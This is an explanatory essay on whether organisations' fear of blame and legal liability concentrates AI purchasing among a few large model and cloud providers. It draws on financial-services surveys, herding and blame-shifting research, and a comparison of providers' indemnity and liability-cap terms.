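# Does liability avoidance concentrate AI deployment in a few providers?

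## What is the claim, and how concentrated are AI and cloud services?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from a company that develops AI models or a cloud company that rents out the computers the models run on. In each case, a handful of companies take most of the business. The usual explanations are economic. Models and data centres cost a great deal to build, good products win customers, and customers find it hard to leave. Another proposed explanation is that organisations choose famous suppliers because the purchase is easy to defend to a boss, a court, an insurer or a regulator, even when another supplier would be safer.

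A *provider* is a company that supplies an AI model or the cloud service it runs on, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few providers supply most of the market. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to answer for breaking a rule. *Liability avoidance* is broader and covers anything a buyer does to reduce its exposure to lawsuits, penalties and blame. Regulators care about concentration largely because of *systemic risk*, the risk that one failure harms many organisations at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that developments in AI were deepening the links across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

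### A bank buys a model

A hypothetical British bank wants a model to draft letters to customers who have fallen behind on their loans. It could buy a well-known model from a large provider through its existing cloud account, buy a model built for debt collection from a smaller company, or run an open-weight model itself, as its engineers would like to do. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its maker usually doesn't promise to cover losses.

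Suppose the bank picks one, and six months later several thousand letters misstate what the customer owes. Customers who sue will most likely sue the bank, since its name is on the letters and their loan contract is with it. Whether the bank can recover anything from the provider depends on the contract between them. It may include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from stated kinds of claim, and will probably include a liability cap, which limits what the provider has to pay.

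The bank would also have to pay any fine. The Treasury's position is that existing rules already oblige regulated firms to manage the risks of their technology, including AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Buying a system does not pass that duty to the seller. Firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency planning for what they buy, as Wraight (2026) pointed out in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Lawyers expect the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

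Several people inside a bank also have reason to worry about blame. In the Bank of England and FCA survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 72% of firms said that executive leadership was accountable for their uses of AI, and most reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. It is less clear what a named executive must do to avoid censure. According to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*, members of Parliament asked the FCA for guidance on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Regulators, firms and vendors also disagree about who should be responsible. In the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of financial regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared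 with 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors. A manager who cannot tell how blame will be assigned has good reason to choose an option that is easy to defend.

### Three motives

Talk of liability avoidance runs three motives together, and in this bank they belong to different people.

The manager who signs the purchase will probably pay no damages if it goes wrong, but may lose a promotion or a job. The manager therefore fears blame and cares how the decision will look to people who know it went wrong. Choosing the option that is easiest to defend, whether or not it is the best, is called *blame avoidance*, and it favors well-known providers.

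The bank's lawyers care about who pays for losses, so they will read the indemnity and the liability cap. A provider's fame doesn't directly affect either. A small company that badly wants its first banking customer could offer to cover more than a large one that doesn't need the sale.

The compliance officer has to show an auditor or a supervisor that the bank has the required controls in place. Compliance differs from security, since a bank can hold every certificate and still run a system that leaks. The officer wants documents, and a provider with a thousand regulated customers has probably written them already. The open-weight model might do better here than one would expect, because the bank could log every output and freeze the version it had tested, but the bank's own staff would have to write the documents.

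So the three might well each recommend a different supplier. Managers could fear blame even if contracts shift almost no liability, so proof of that fear does not establish that contracts shift liability.

### A strong version and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that these motives are the main cause of concentration, and that without them buyers would spread their business over many more providers. The weak form is that they are one cause among several. Without them, scale, quality and the cost of switching would still concentrate the market, but somewhat less, more slowly, or around different providers.

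If the strong claim is right, a government could reduce market concentration by changing who pays when AI fails. If only the weak claim is right, the same reform might be worth having for other reasons but would have little effect on concentration.

Both versions of the claim predict a concentrated market, as does every rival explanation, so we cannot tell from market shares alone which is correct. The shares can show how much concentration there is to explain and where in the supply chain it occurs.

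### The layers of supply

The AI market consists of several markets, each layered on another. In a contribution to the Cambridge report for the Bank for International Settlements (an institution that serves central banks), economists Vatsala Shreeti, Kumar Rishabh and Jon Frost divide AI supply into five layers: specialised chips and other hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models, and the applications that people use. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to many tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them.

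The layers make it hard for a deployer to know whom it depends on. Suppose the bank does buy its letters from the small debt-collection company. That company may have built its product on an OpenAI model, which may run in Microsoft's data centres, on chips that Nvidia designed and another company manufactured. The bank's list of suppliers would show only the debt-collection company. Concentration therefore needs to be measured at each layer, because hundreds of application vendors can depend on the same two or three models.

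A deployer chooses its application and usually has some say over the model and the cloud, but it almost never chooses the chips. Liability avoidance by deployers therefore doesn't explain why chip supply is concentrated, and the claim has to be judged on the cloud, model and application layers.

Some companies sell at several layers at once, which blurs even these boundaries. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) therefore treat AI supply as a network in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 large model developers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. Their map links about 9,700 organisations in finance and well beyond it. Supply could still be concentrated if most of the links lead back to the same few companies. The map is incomplete because public documents leave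 out private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model developers from which the search began. Cen and colleagues also say that responsibility for a system fragments when many organisations jointly produce and deploy it, which bears on the bank's letters.

### The British survey

Finance is a sensible place to look for liability avoidance because few buyers answer to so many supervisors and auditors. If the motive doesn't influence banks, it probably has little influence anywhere. The best recent source is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, which the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October.

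The survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The sample does not represent the whole sector, and the regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Firms with active AI programmes may have been more likely to respond.

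Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, firms rated materiality themselves, based on a system's impact, including factors such as the number of customers affected and the system's weight in business decisions.

That second jump needs care. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, compared with 16% in 2024, although the absolute number rose. So highly material systems bought from outside suppliers fell from between 5% and 6% of all reported systems to a little under 4%, even as their share of highly material systems grew. Wraight also reported that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey, so a change in how a few large institutions rate their systems could move the 53% figure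 considerably. I would still treat that figure as telling, because more than half of the systems came from outside even on a narrow definition of what matters. But it doesn't measure concentration, since the same 53% could come from three suppliers or three hundred.

Firms know much less about third-party AI systems than about their own. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. This is roughly what one would expect if buyers want evidence they can show others, but people also buy most complicated products this way. Perhaps more suggestively, third parties supplied a third of AI uses overall in 2024 but 64% of those in risk and compliance departments, whose staff deal regularly with regulators. However, human resources departments bought in 65%,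 so the explanation may simply be that neither department employs many engineers.

Other answers suggest that these firms do not think buying AI from a third party relieves them of its risks. Among respondents, 40% cited information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on their use of third-party AI, and 34% cited limited transparency. About half found it difficult to oversee systems that outside companies supply or influence.

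The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all those named, somewhat less than in 2022, but that survey had 118 respondents and counted only cloud providers. These figures are not enough to establish a trend, but the cloud layer was highly concentrated throughout.

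For models, by contrast, the top three providers accounted for 18% of those named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. ChatGPT was released and the rush to foundation models began between the two surveys. Bank managers presumably feared blame in 2022 too, and had the same regulators, so if that fear stayed constant, it cannot explain the jump by itself. The obvious candidate is the shift to foundation models, since few companies can afford to build a leading one. A defender of the strong claim could reply that generative AI frightened managers more than older models had and led them to seek protection, and the shares would be consistent with that too.

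### The Cambridge survey

The Cambridge survey is broader but less precise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators, with operations across 151 jurisdictions. Participation was again voluntary, and smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of the sample. Respondents could select every provider they used, and the researchers warn that the cloud answers do not reflect actual market shares.

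The table gives the percentage of firms using each leading provider. The top three's share is calculated by dividing the published counts, leaving out answers such as "on-premises".

| | All firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google models | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic models | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| **Top three's share of mentions of ten model providers** | 64% | 65% | 61% |
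| Amazon Web Services | 46% | 57% | 29% |
| Microsoft Azure | 29% | 19% | 43% |
| Google Cloud | 24% | 28% | 19% |
| **Top three's share of mentions of eight cloud companies** | 89% | 88% | 90% |

Comparing the last two columns gives a crude test of whether liability avoidance is the main cause of concentration. If it were, traditional banks and insurers should be more concentrated among the leading providers than fintechs, the younger technology-led firms, because they tend to have larger compliance departments and more layers of management. Instead, they are slightly less concentrated on models, and the two groups are almost level on cloud. This is only weak evidence against the strong claim, because fintechs also answer to regulators, many of them sell to banks that will vet their suppliers, and differences of a few points mean little in samples of this size.

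Fintechs favour Amazon's cloud, while traditional institutions favour Microsoft's. Many of those institutions have presumably bought office software from Microsoft for decades. Microsoft may be the easiest choice for a bank manager to defend, or it may need the least new work. The wish to make a defensible choice could therefore affect which provider leads a market without making the market more concentrated.

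Leading providers can also lose share. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* cites figures from Evident, which tracks AI in banking. OpenAI's share of the AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks fell from about half to about a third over roughly eighteen months, ending in late 2025. The banks turned increasingly to other providers, including Anthropic and Google. They were evidently willing to switch, but much of the movement seems to have been between very large providers.

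Cloud looks even more concentrated when measured by the share of firms served. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the summary of the Cambridge findings, estimate that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the industry. More regulators (43%) than firms (28%) expressed concern about concentration. A firm bears the consequences itself if it chooses a supplier that is hard to defend, but the harm from every firm choosing the same supplier falls largely on others.

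### Beyond finance

Looking beyond finance, Shreeti, Rishabh and Frost compare the world's twenty largest AI companies by market value. The top seven, all American, are worth more than twice as much as the other thirteen combined. Many of the twenty operate in most or all layers of the AI supply chain.

This is a blunt measure of size. The valuations cover whole companies, so Apple's phones and Tesla's cars count towards the total, and share prices reflect what investors hope for as well as what customers buy. The valuations do show that the top companies are much larger than those just beneath them, and that this pattern does not depend on the habits of banks. They do not show any company's share of AI sales to hospitals, law firms or governments.

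### What a share of relationships leaves out

The British figure of 79% counts supplier relationships regardless of their size. Suppose ten banks each have three cloud suppliers, and each bank runs 90% of its computing with company A, a little with company B, and a little with a local firm that no other bank uses. The top three suppliers then hold 21 of the 30 relationships, or 70%, and an outage at A stops 90% of every bank's computing. If every bank instead divided its work evenly among A, B and C, the top three's share would rise to 100%, but the market may well be safer because an outage at A would stop only a third of each bank's computing.

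A survey's questions also affect how concentrated the market appears. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked each firm to list its top three providers in each of three categories: cloud, models and data. The survey therefore left out any other suppliers. Such a survey can also miss indirect dependence. The bank that bought its letters from a small debt-collection company would report that company, but might not mention the developer whose model the company used.

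A share of relationships also doesn't measure how hard it would be to leave a provider. Two banks may each report one relationship with Amazon, though one could move within a month and the other would need three years. The 79% figure doesn't distinguish banks that chose a provider out of fear from banks that chose the same provider on the merits.

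## Why would a manager choose the best-known provider to avoid blame?

Corporate computer buyers have an old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold* is from a 1978 trade magazine. By the 1990s people were saying the same of Microsoft, so any truth in the saying is about market leaders in general rather than IBM's machines.

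The usual explanation is that the manager is spending someone else's money. According to Barber, Heath and Odean's *Reason based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, managers often bought expensive IBM computers when cheaper rivals were probably equally good, because IBM's name gave them a defense if anything went wrong. SMB IT Journal's *No One Ever Got Fired For Buying…* (2016) makes the stronger claim that choosing IBM kept the buyer out of trouble regardless of what the system cost or how well it worked.

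In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about people who manage investment funds for others. He argued that an unconventional fund manager who succeeds only confirms the general belief that the manager is rash, and one who fails gets little mercy. He therefore warned that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

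Keynes did not say why clients would judge this way. A client's loss is the same whether or not other managers' clients also lost money. Conformity protects a manager only if whoever judges the manager has some reason to forgive a mistake that many others made.

### Sharing the blame

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers one reason. In its model, which Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) present in simplified form in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each manager may be able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each receives a private signal about whether the investment will pay off, which is informative if the manager is able and noise otherwise. Employers later see each manager's choice and the investment's outcome, and revise their opinion of each manager's ability. The managers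 care only about that opinion.

The argument assumes that two able managers who look at the same facts tend to reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, while two poor ones guess independently. So when two managers agree, employers have some evidence that both are able, even if the managers were wrong.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all managers are able, so employers start out giving the second manager a 50% chance of being able. Able managers read an investment correctly 80% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. Two able managers always read it the same way, and the investment has a 50% chance of paying off. The table shows the employers' updated estimate if they take both managers' choices as honest reports of what they saw.

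| How the second manager's choice turned out | Estimated chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and so was the first manager's | 65% |
| Right, but the first manager's was wrong | 53% |
| Wrong, and so was the first manager's | 46% |
| Wrong, but the first manager's was right | 13% |

In the sharing-the-blame effect, the second manager loses four points of reputation for a mistake that another manager also makes, and 37 points for making the same mistake alone.

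If the first manager invests and the second manager's own signal is bad, the two signals cancel out, and the second manager thinks the odds are even. Refusing to invest would leave employers' estimate of the second manager's ability at 53% or 13%, depending on how the investment turns out, for an average of 33%. Copying would leave it at 65% or 46%, for an average of 56%. The second manager therefore copies, and would have copied with a good signal too. Employers who realize this will learn nothing from the agreement, so their estimate of the copier will stay at 50%, which is still above 33%. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability.

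When many managers choose one after another, they all copy the first, so an entire industry's choice can depend on what one person happened to see. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that such copying can be rational for managers but inefficient for society.

The table does not quite support Keynes's remark, since succeeding alone (53%) beats failing with others (46%). Copying is still the better choice because failing alone is so damaging and a dissenter cannot be sure of being right.

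### Copying without shared blame

Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on able managers making the same mistakes. If able managers' readings were independent, the table would contain only two numbers, 62% for a right choice and 29% for a wrong one, whatever the other manager did. So the second manager in the example would have no reason to copy.

Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that this holds only in a special case. In the symmetrical example above, the investment must have exactly a 50% chance of paying off. Suppose instead that everyone initially gives it a 60% chance. After the first manager invests, the second receives an average estimate of 48% for copying and 42% for refusing, even with independent signals. The second manager copies because the popular choice is more likely to look right.

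This matters for AI purchases because most buyers probably start out believing that a leading provider is adequate, so they could converge on it even without shared blame. That would be a milder problem than the one in the IBM saying, since a reasonable starting belief may be correct. But managers would still be ignoring what they privately knew about a smaller supplier.

Buyers who don't care about their reputations may also copy others, because other people's choices carry information. In the basic model that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, each person has a private signal about which option is better and sees earlier choices, but not the reasons for them. Once one option leads by two, it is rational for everyone who follows to ignore their own signal and pick the leader. If each private signal is right 55% of the time, the herd ends up wrong about 43% of the time, hardly better than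 the 45% for one person deciding alone. In a stock market, each purchase raises the share price, which can stop such a herd. A software company doesn't usually raise its price with each new customer, so price is a weaker check on herding in the market for AI.

Market shares alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Bikhchandani and Sharma found the same problem in finance, where most empirical studies measured how much investors clustered without testing why.

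### A choice between two providers

The manager's problem is easier to see when the failure rates are known. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Provider A is famous and fails its customers in 5% of years. Provider B is obscure and fails in 3% of years. When A fails, the boss blames the manager who chose it 10% of the time. When B fails, the boss blames the manager 60% of the time. The manager's yearly risk of blame is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that lead to blame:

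- With A: 5% × 10% = 0.5%
- With B: 3% × 60% = 1.8%

A manager who cares only about avoiding blame picks A, although B is safer. If a thousand such managers choose A instead of B, 13 fewer are blamed each year, but their employers have 20 more failures. These managers would choose B only if its failure rate were below 0.83%, less than a sixth of A's.

The manager's choice depends on the ratio between the two blame rates. If the boss blamed the manager equally often for either provider's failures, the manager would choose B, however harsh the boss was. Blame pushes buyers towards famous providers only when bosses are harsher about unfamiliar ones. With the other numbers unchanged, the manager would switch to B once the boss blamed the manager for more than 36% of A's failures.

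The gap in blame may also grow with A's market share. The more firms use A, the more ordinary the choice looks, and the less a boss can blame a manager for it. This could turn a small lead into a large one. But managers presumably compare themselves with people in similar firms, so different industries could settle on different safe providers.

### How often managers protect themselves

Managers admit fairly often to making choices that protect themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in one large German public administration. They described a decision as defensive when the manager passes over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that protects the manager. They asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, with about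 80% of managers reporting at least one and 17% reporting at least five.

The researchers thought these figures were probably too low, because people tend to under-report such things even in anonymous surveys. Superiors who feared embarrassing answers may also not have passed the invitation on to their staff.

On the other hand, the question covers much more than fear of blame. Of the examples managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from above. One manager kept an unsuitable senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation. Managers may well give in to a superior when purchasing too, if the chief executive already likes a famous provider, but that differs from the calculation in the example. Most of these managers also did not see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively, so managers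 can evidently fear blame without much fear of lawsuits.

In one example, a manager had stayed with an outside IT support firm whose service was very bad, and conceded that the office should have made the effort to find another. Artinger and colleagues classed this as a lack of motivation. Such inertia may also keep customers with large AI providers, and it has little to do with making a choice that looks defensible.

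Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated mistakes as something to learn from instead of searching for a culprit. This fits the theory, but every answer came from the same questionnaire, and the full set of factors explained only about 13% of the variation between managers. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on cause, from a scenario experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when a scenario combined low psychological safety, where people did not feel safe admitting mistakes, with leaders who lacked authenticity. The researchers estimated that forgone opportunities cost 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, which they called a first estimate.

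### Paying someone else to take the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) measured blame with money rather than self-reports. The study recruited 920 students in Zurich for seven versions of a game. In the main version, 144 students played once in groups of four. One player, the decider, could split 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for the decider and a second player and one each for the two receivers. The decider could also require the second player, the delegate, to choose instead. Afterwards, one of the receivers could give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

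Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When a delegate chose it for them, they lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have understood this, since 17% delegated when receivers could not punish and 56% did when receivers could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly. When other students played ten rounds with changing partners, the share delegating rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

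People can shift blame by delegating a decision, and they do so deliberately. For AI, this explains why a manager would buy a system better than it explains why they would choose a famous provider. The delegate in the Zurich experiment was an anonymous student with no reputation, yet still received most of the punishment. On this evidence, the bank's manager could shift blame to the small debt-collection company about as well as to OpenAI. Blame avoidance would concentrate deployment in well-known providers only if the people assigning blame also thought that picking an obscure delegate was careless. The receivers in the experiment had no reason to think this, because deciders could not choose between delegates.

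### Delegating to a machine

A manager who buys AI delegates work to a machine as well as to a company. Bartling and Fischbacher tested a crude version of this by letting deciders delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, the decider lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die reduced the decider's loss by much less than delegating to a person had.

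*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found a different result with an algorithm. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own score or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the researchers programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish the participant who had made the choice. After bad results, delegators fared significantly better if a machine had failed than if a person had. After good results, the type of delegate made no difference. Participants did not appear to anticipate this, because they delegated to machines no more often than to people.

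Later studies give less reason to expect that relying on AI will protect someone from blame. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants judged people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. They held those people more responsible if the advice came from AI than if it came from a human, but punished them no differently. In Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame* (2025), blaming one party more meant blaming the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. People may therefore be able to shift blame to a machine, but the result gives no reason to think this is easier than shifting it to another person.

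The experiment closest to the bank's case is *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), in which one participant made a risky investment on behalf of another and could either decide alone or use an algorithm. The other participant, acting as a boss or client, then gave a reward or a penalty. These rewards and penalties depended on how the investment turned out, whether the person or the algorithm had made the decision. The investors also did not rely on the algorithm more when they knew they would be judged after the result. If bosses behave like this, using AI will not protect the bank's manager from blame once the letters have gone wrong.

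People may still like to delegate to AI for other reasons. Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality* reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral decision. They handed it over more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was a human. That could help explain demand for AI, but it doesn't explain why a manager would buy from one provider over another.

### How well this carries over to AI purchases

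A manager can share the blame for a failure only if other firms suffer it too. When a large cloud provider goes down, all the customers who depend on the same systems go down with it, and a manager can point to competitors in the same position. Hundreds of firms may use the same model as the bank, but only the bank sent its customers letters that misstated what they owed, and the obvious question would be why nobody there had checked. Choosing a well-known provider should therefore protect a manager best against blame for outages and breaches at the provider, and least against blame for errors in the bank's own use of AI.

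The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model pick investments, whereas someone who buys AI also has to make it work. *Managers as Administrators* (Dasgupta and Sarafidis, 2005) models managers who add value by carrying out solutions and differ in how well they do it. They too may choose tasks that do not suit the problem. In every equilibrium where managers do not randomise their choices, they ignore their private information. At the bank, a manager who knew that the specialist model was better at debt letters might therefore ignore that knowledge.

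Large purchases usually need several signatures, which can either weaken or strengthen the pull toward a well-known provider. If eight people approve a system that fails, their employer learns little about any one of them, so each has less need of a famous name as protection from blame. But a committee also has to agree on a reason for its choice, and a provider's reputation is a reason that nobody needs to explain. A well-known provider may also have the paperwork that regulators ask for. Keynes suspected that groups made people more reluctant to depart from convention. He wrote that unconventional investors met most criticism where "committees or boards or banks" managed the funds, though this was only his opinion, and it was about investors.

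Boards can push the other way by asking why so much depends on one supplier. In the example, each such question raises the blame rate for A's failures, and the manager switches to B once that rate passes 36%. A safer response for the manager is to add a second well-known provider, which satisfies the board without exposing anyone to the risk of choosing a little-known one. The banks that reduced their reliance on OpenAI while turning to Anthropic and Google did much the same, though they may simply have preferred those models for some tasks.

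A famous provider's failures are also harder to keep quiet. The boss will read about A's outage in the news, while a small supplier's outage may never be mentioned outside the IT department. If the boss heard about every failure of A but fewer than 28% of B's, the manager in the example would be safer with B. But the news reports would also show that A's other customers were affected, which would give the manager a better excuse.

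Duncan Epping, who writes about computing infrastructure, doubts that anyone gets fired for choosing a supplier. Epping thinks people lose their jobs for running systems badly, for example by misconfiguring them and losing data. In a dozen web searches, Epping found nobody who had been fired for buying from a less famous storage company, but this is weak evidence because employers seldom announce why they dismissed someone. If Epping is right, the 60% blame rate in the example is far too high. Managers might still fear blame, since what they expect can differ from what happens, as it did for the delegators in Feier and colleagues' experiment.

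None of these studies was designed to observe people choosing a technology supplier. The evidence from the trade itself is a popular saying and a few opinion columns, which disagree. Barber and colleagues mention IBM buyers only in passing, in a paper about investors who had their own money at stake. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking purchasing managers to choose between a famous supplier and a lesser-known one with a lower failure rate. They would tell some of the managers that a superior will review the choice if the system fails, then compare how often each group picks the famous supplier. If the two groups chose alike, fear of blame would be a poor explanation for the popularity of large providers.

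## How much legal liability does a buyer shed by using a large provider?

Fear of blame may push a manager towards a famous provider, but the company's lawyers care about who would pay if the system did harm. The large providers' published standard contracts are fairly clear on this. The providers agree to cover copyright and similar claims over their models' output, and accept very little responsibility for anything else.

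### Two claims for $5 million

Suppose a company pays a large provider $200,000 a year for a model. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a publisher sues a company for $5 million because an advertisement the company generated with a large provider's model copies one of the publisher's articles. If the company has met the provider's conditions, the provider runs the defence and pays whatever the court awards. The provider's usual liability cap does not apply, so the company loses little beyond staff time.

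Suppose instead that the model misreads a supply contract, and the company loses $5 million by acting on the mistake. A wrong answer alone rarely gives the company legal grounds for a claim against the provider, because providers do not promise accurate output. Even with good grounds, the company usually cannot recover lost profits or other indirect losses, which may make up most of the $5 million. The contract limits recovery of the rest to about a year's fees, so the company recovers at most $200,000 and bears at least 96% of the loss.

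Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap. With a cap of five years' fees, this company would still bear 80% of the loss.

### What the copyright promise covers

By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and others had promised to protect paying customers against intellectual property claims over AI output, and Anthropic then did the same, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. A rights holder may object that a model was trained on its work or that a particular output copies it. Google Cloud offers a separate indemnity for each type of claim, while Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers both in one clause.

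The promise applies only to products the provider has chosen. Google's wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* excludes free use and use paid for with credits. The only foundation models on Google Cloud's list of covered services are Google's own, such as Gemini and Imagen. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, also covers a list of its own services, and it added three in August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

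AWS customers can also use other developers' models through Bedrock, but AWS treats these as third-party content. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that the seller's licence may apply. A bank that uses two models through one Amazon account may therefore have Amazon's indemnity for one model but only the developer's terms for the other.

The promise often doesn't cover new features either. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude beta services and a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Microsoft excludes its Early Access Previews.

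The buyer must also meet conditions, and Microsoft's are the most demanding. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* require customers who build their own applications on its Azure OpenAI Service to include a standing instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright, test the application for copied material, deal with any significant copying they find, and keep a report of the results. For some uses, such as open-ended writing, they must also keep particular filters switched on. A customer who makes a claim must prove it did all this. Berry (2025), an analyst who covers Microsoft, concluded that few customers would meet the conditions.

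Customers of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, whose safety systems are fixed, do not face those extra requirements. Buyers who change the product least can therefore keep their cover most easily. A customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, loses cover for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets that service's conditions, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026).

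Small differences in wording could decide a claim. If the company's staff lightly edited the advertisement before publishing it, Anthropic's indemnity should still cover a passage the model copied, because it excludes claims only to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes. OpenAI withholds its indemnity where the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, that would exclude many ordinary business uses, though a court or arbitrator might read it more narrowly.

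Most deployers also face little risk of this kind. Current lawsuits over training data generally involve developers rather than the businesses that use their models, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. The providers' promise is valuable to a company that publishes what the model writes, but much less valuable to one that uses the model to sort invoices.

### What the providers leave to the customer

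Providers make customers responsible for checking output. Anthropic requires customers to evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose and to warn their own users against relying on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for assessing accuracy, and it also holds them responsible for the actions its AI agents take on their behalf. Google has stated that AI output in its office software is not meant to satisfy a customer's legal or regulatory obligations, according to terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*.

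The caps on other claims are similar. Anthropic's covers negligence as well as breach of contract. OpenAI's does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the version dated January 2026 still limits claims to twelve months' payments. Microsoft counts only what the customer paid for the product that failed, according to a contract clause published by Law Insider. If the company in the example had split its $200,000 evenly between four Microsoft products, its cap would be $50,000.

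| Provider | Claims it pays without a cap | What the buyer must do | Limit on most other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over output from covered products | Use the filters; for configurable services, also add the copyright instruction, test and keep the report | 12 months' payments for the product |
| Google Cloud | Intellectual property claims over training data and over output from listed Google services | Pay for the service, use the safety tools, stop using output after a complaint | 12 months' fees |
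| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over its services and their output | Use the safety features, avoid beta services, leave output unmodified | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over training data and output | Pay for the service and keep to its terms | 12 months' fees |
| AWS | Intellectual property claims over output from listed Amazon services | Enable the filters, keep records, stop using output after a complaint | 12 months' payments for the service |

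All five withhold cover for output that the customer knew, or should have known, was infringing.

Articles on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. The figure comes from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and appears in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (2025), an article on Stanford Law School's website. It is less alarming than it looks because caps were almost as common in ordinary software contracts. It also doesn't show how high the caps are or which claims are exempt. The five large providers would all count towards the 88%, yet they pay qualifying copyright claims in full.

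The customer also takes on duties to the provider. Anthropic's customers must defend it against claims about the data they supply, or about use that breaks its usage policy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement went further, requiring customers to cover claims related to any application they built on its models. Neither company's liability cap limits these duties. If a borrower who received a wrong letter sued OpenAI as well as the bank, the bank could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs.

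### Who secures what

Cloud companies and their customers divide security in a similar way, under the shared responsibility model described in Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*. The cloud provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines between customers, while the customer secures its own data, user accounts, settings and applications. A customer who rents bare computing power has the most to secure, and one who buys finished software has the least.

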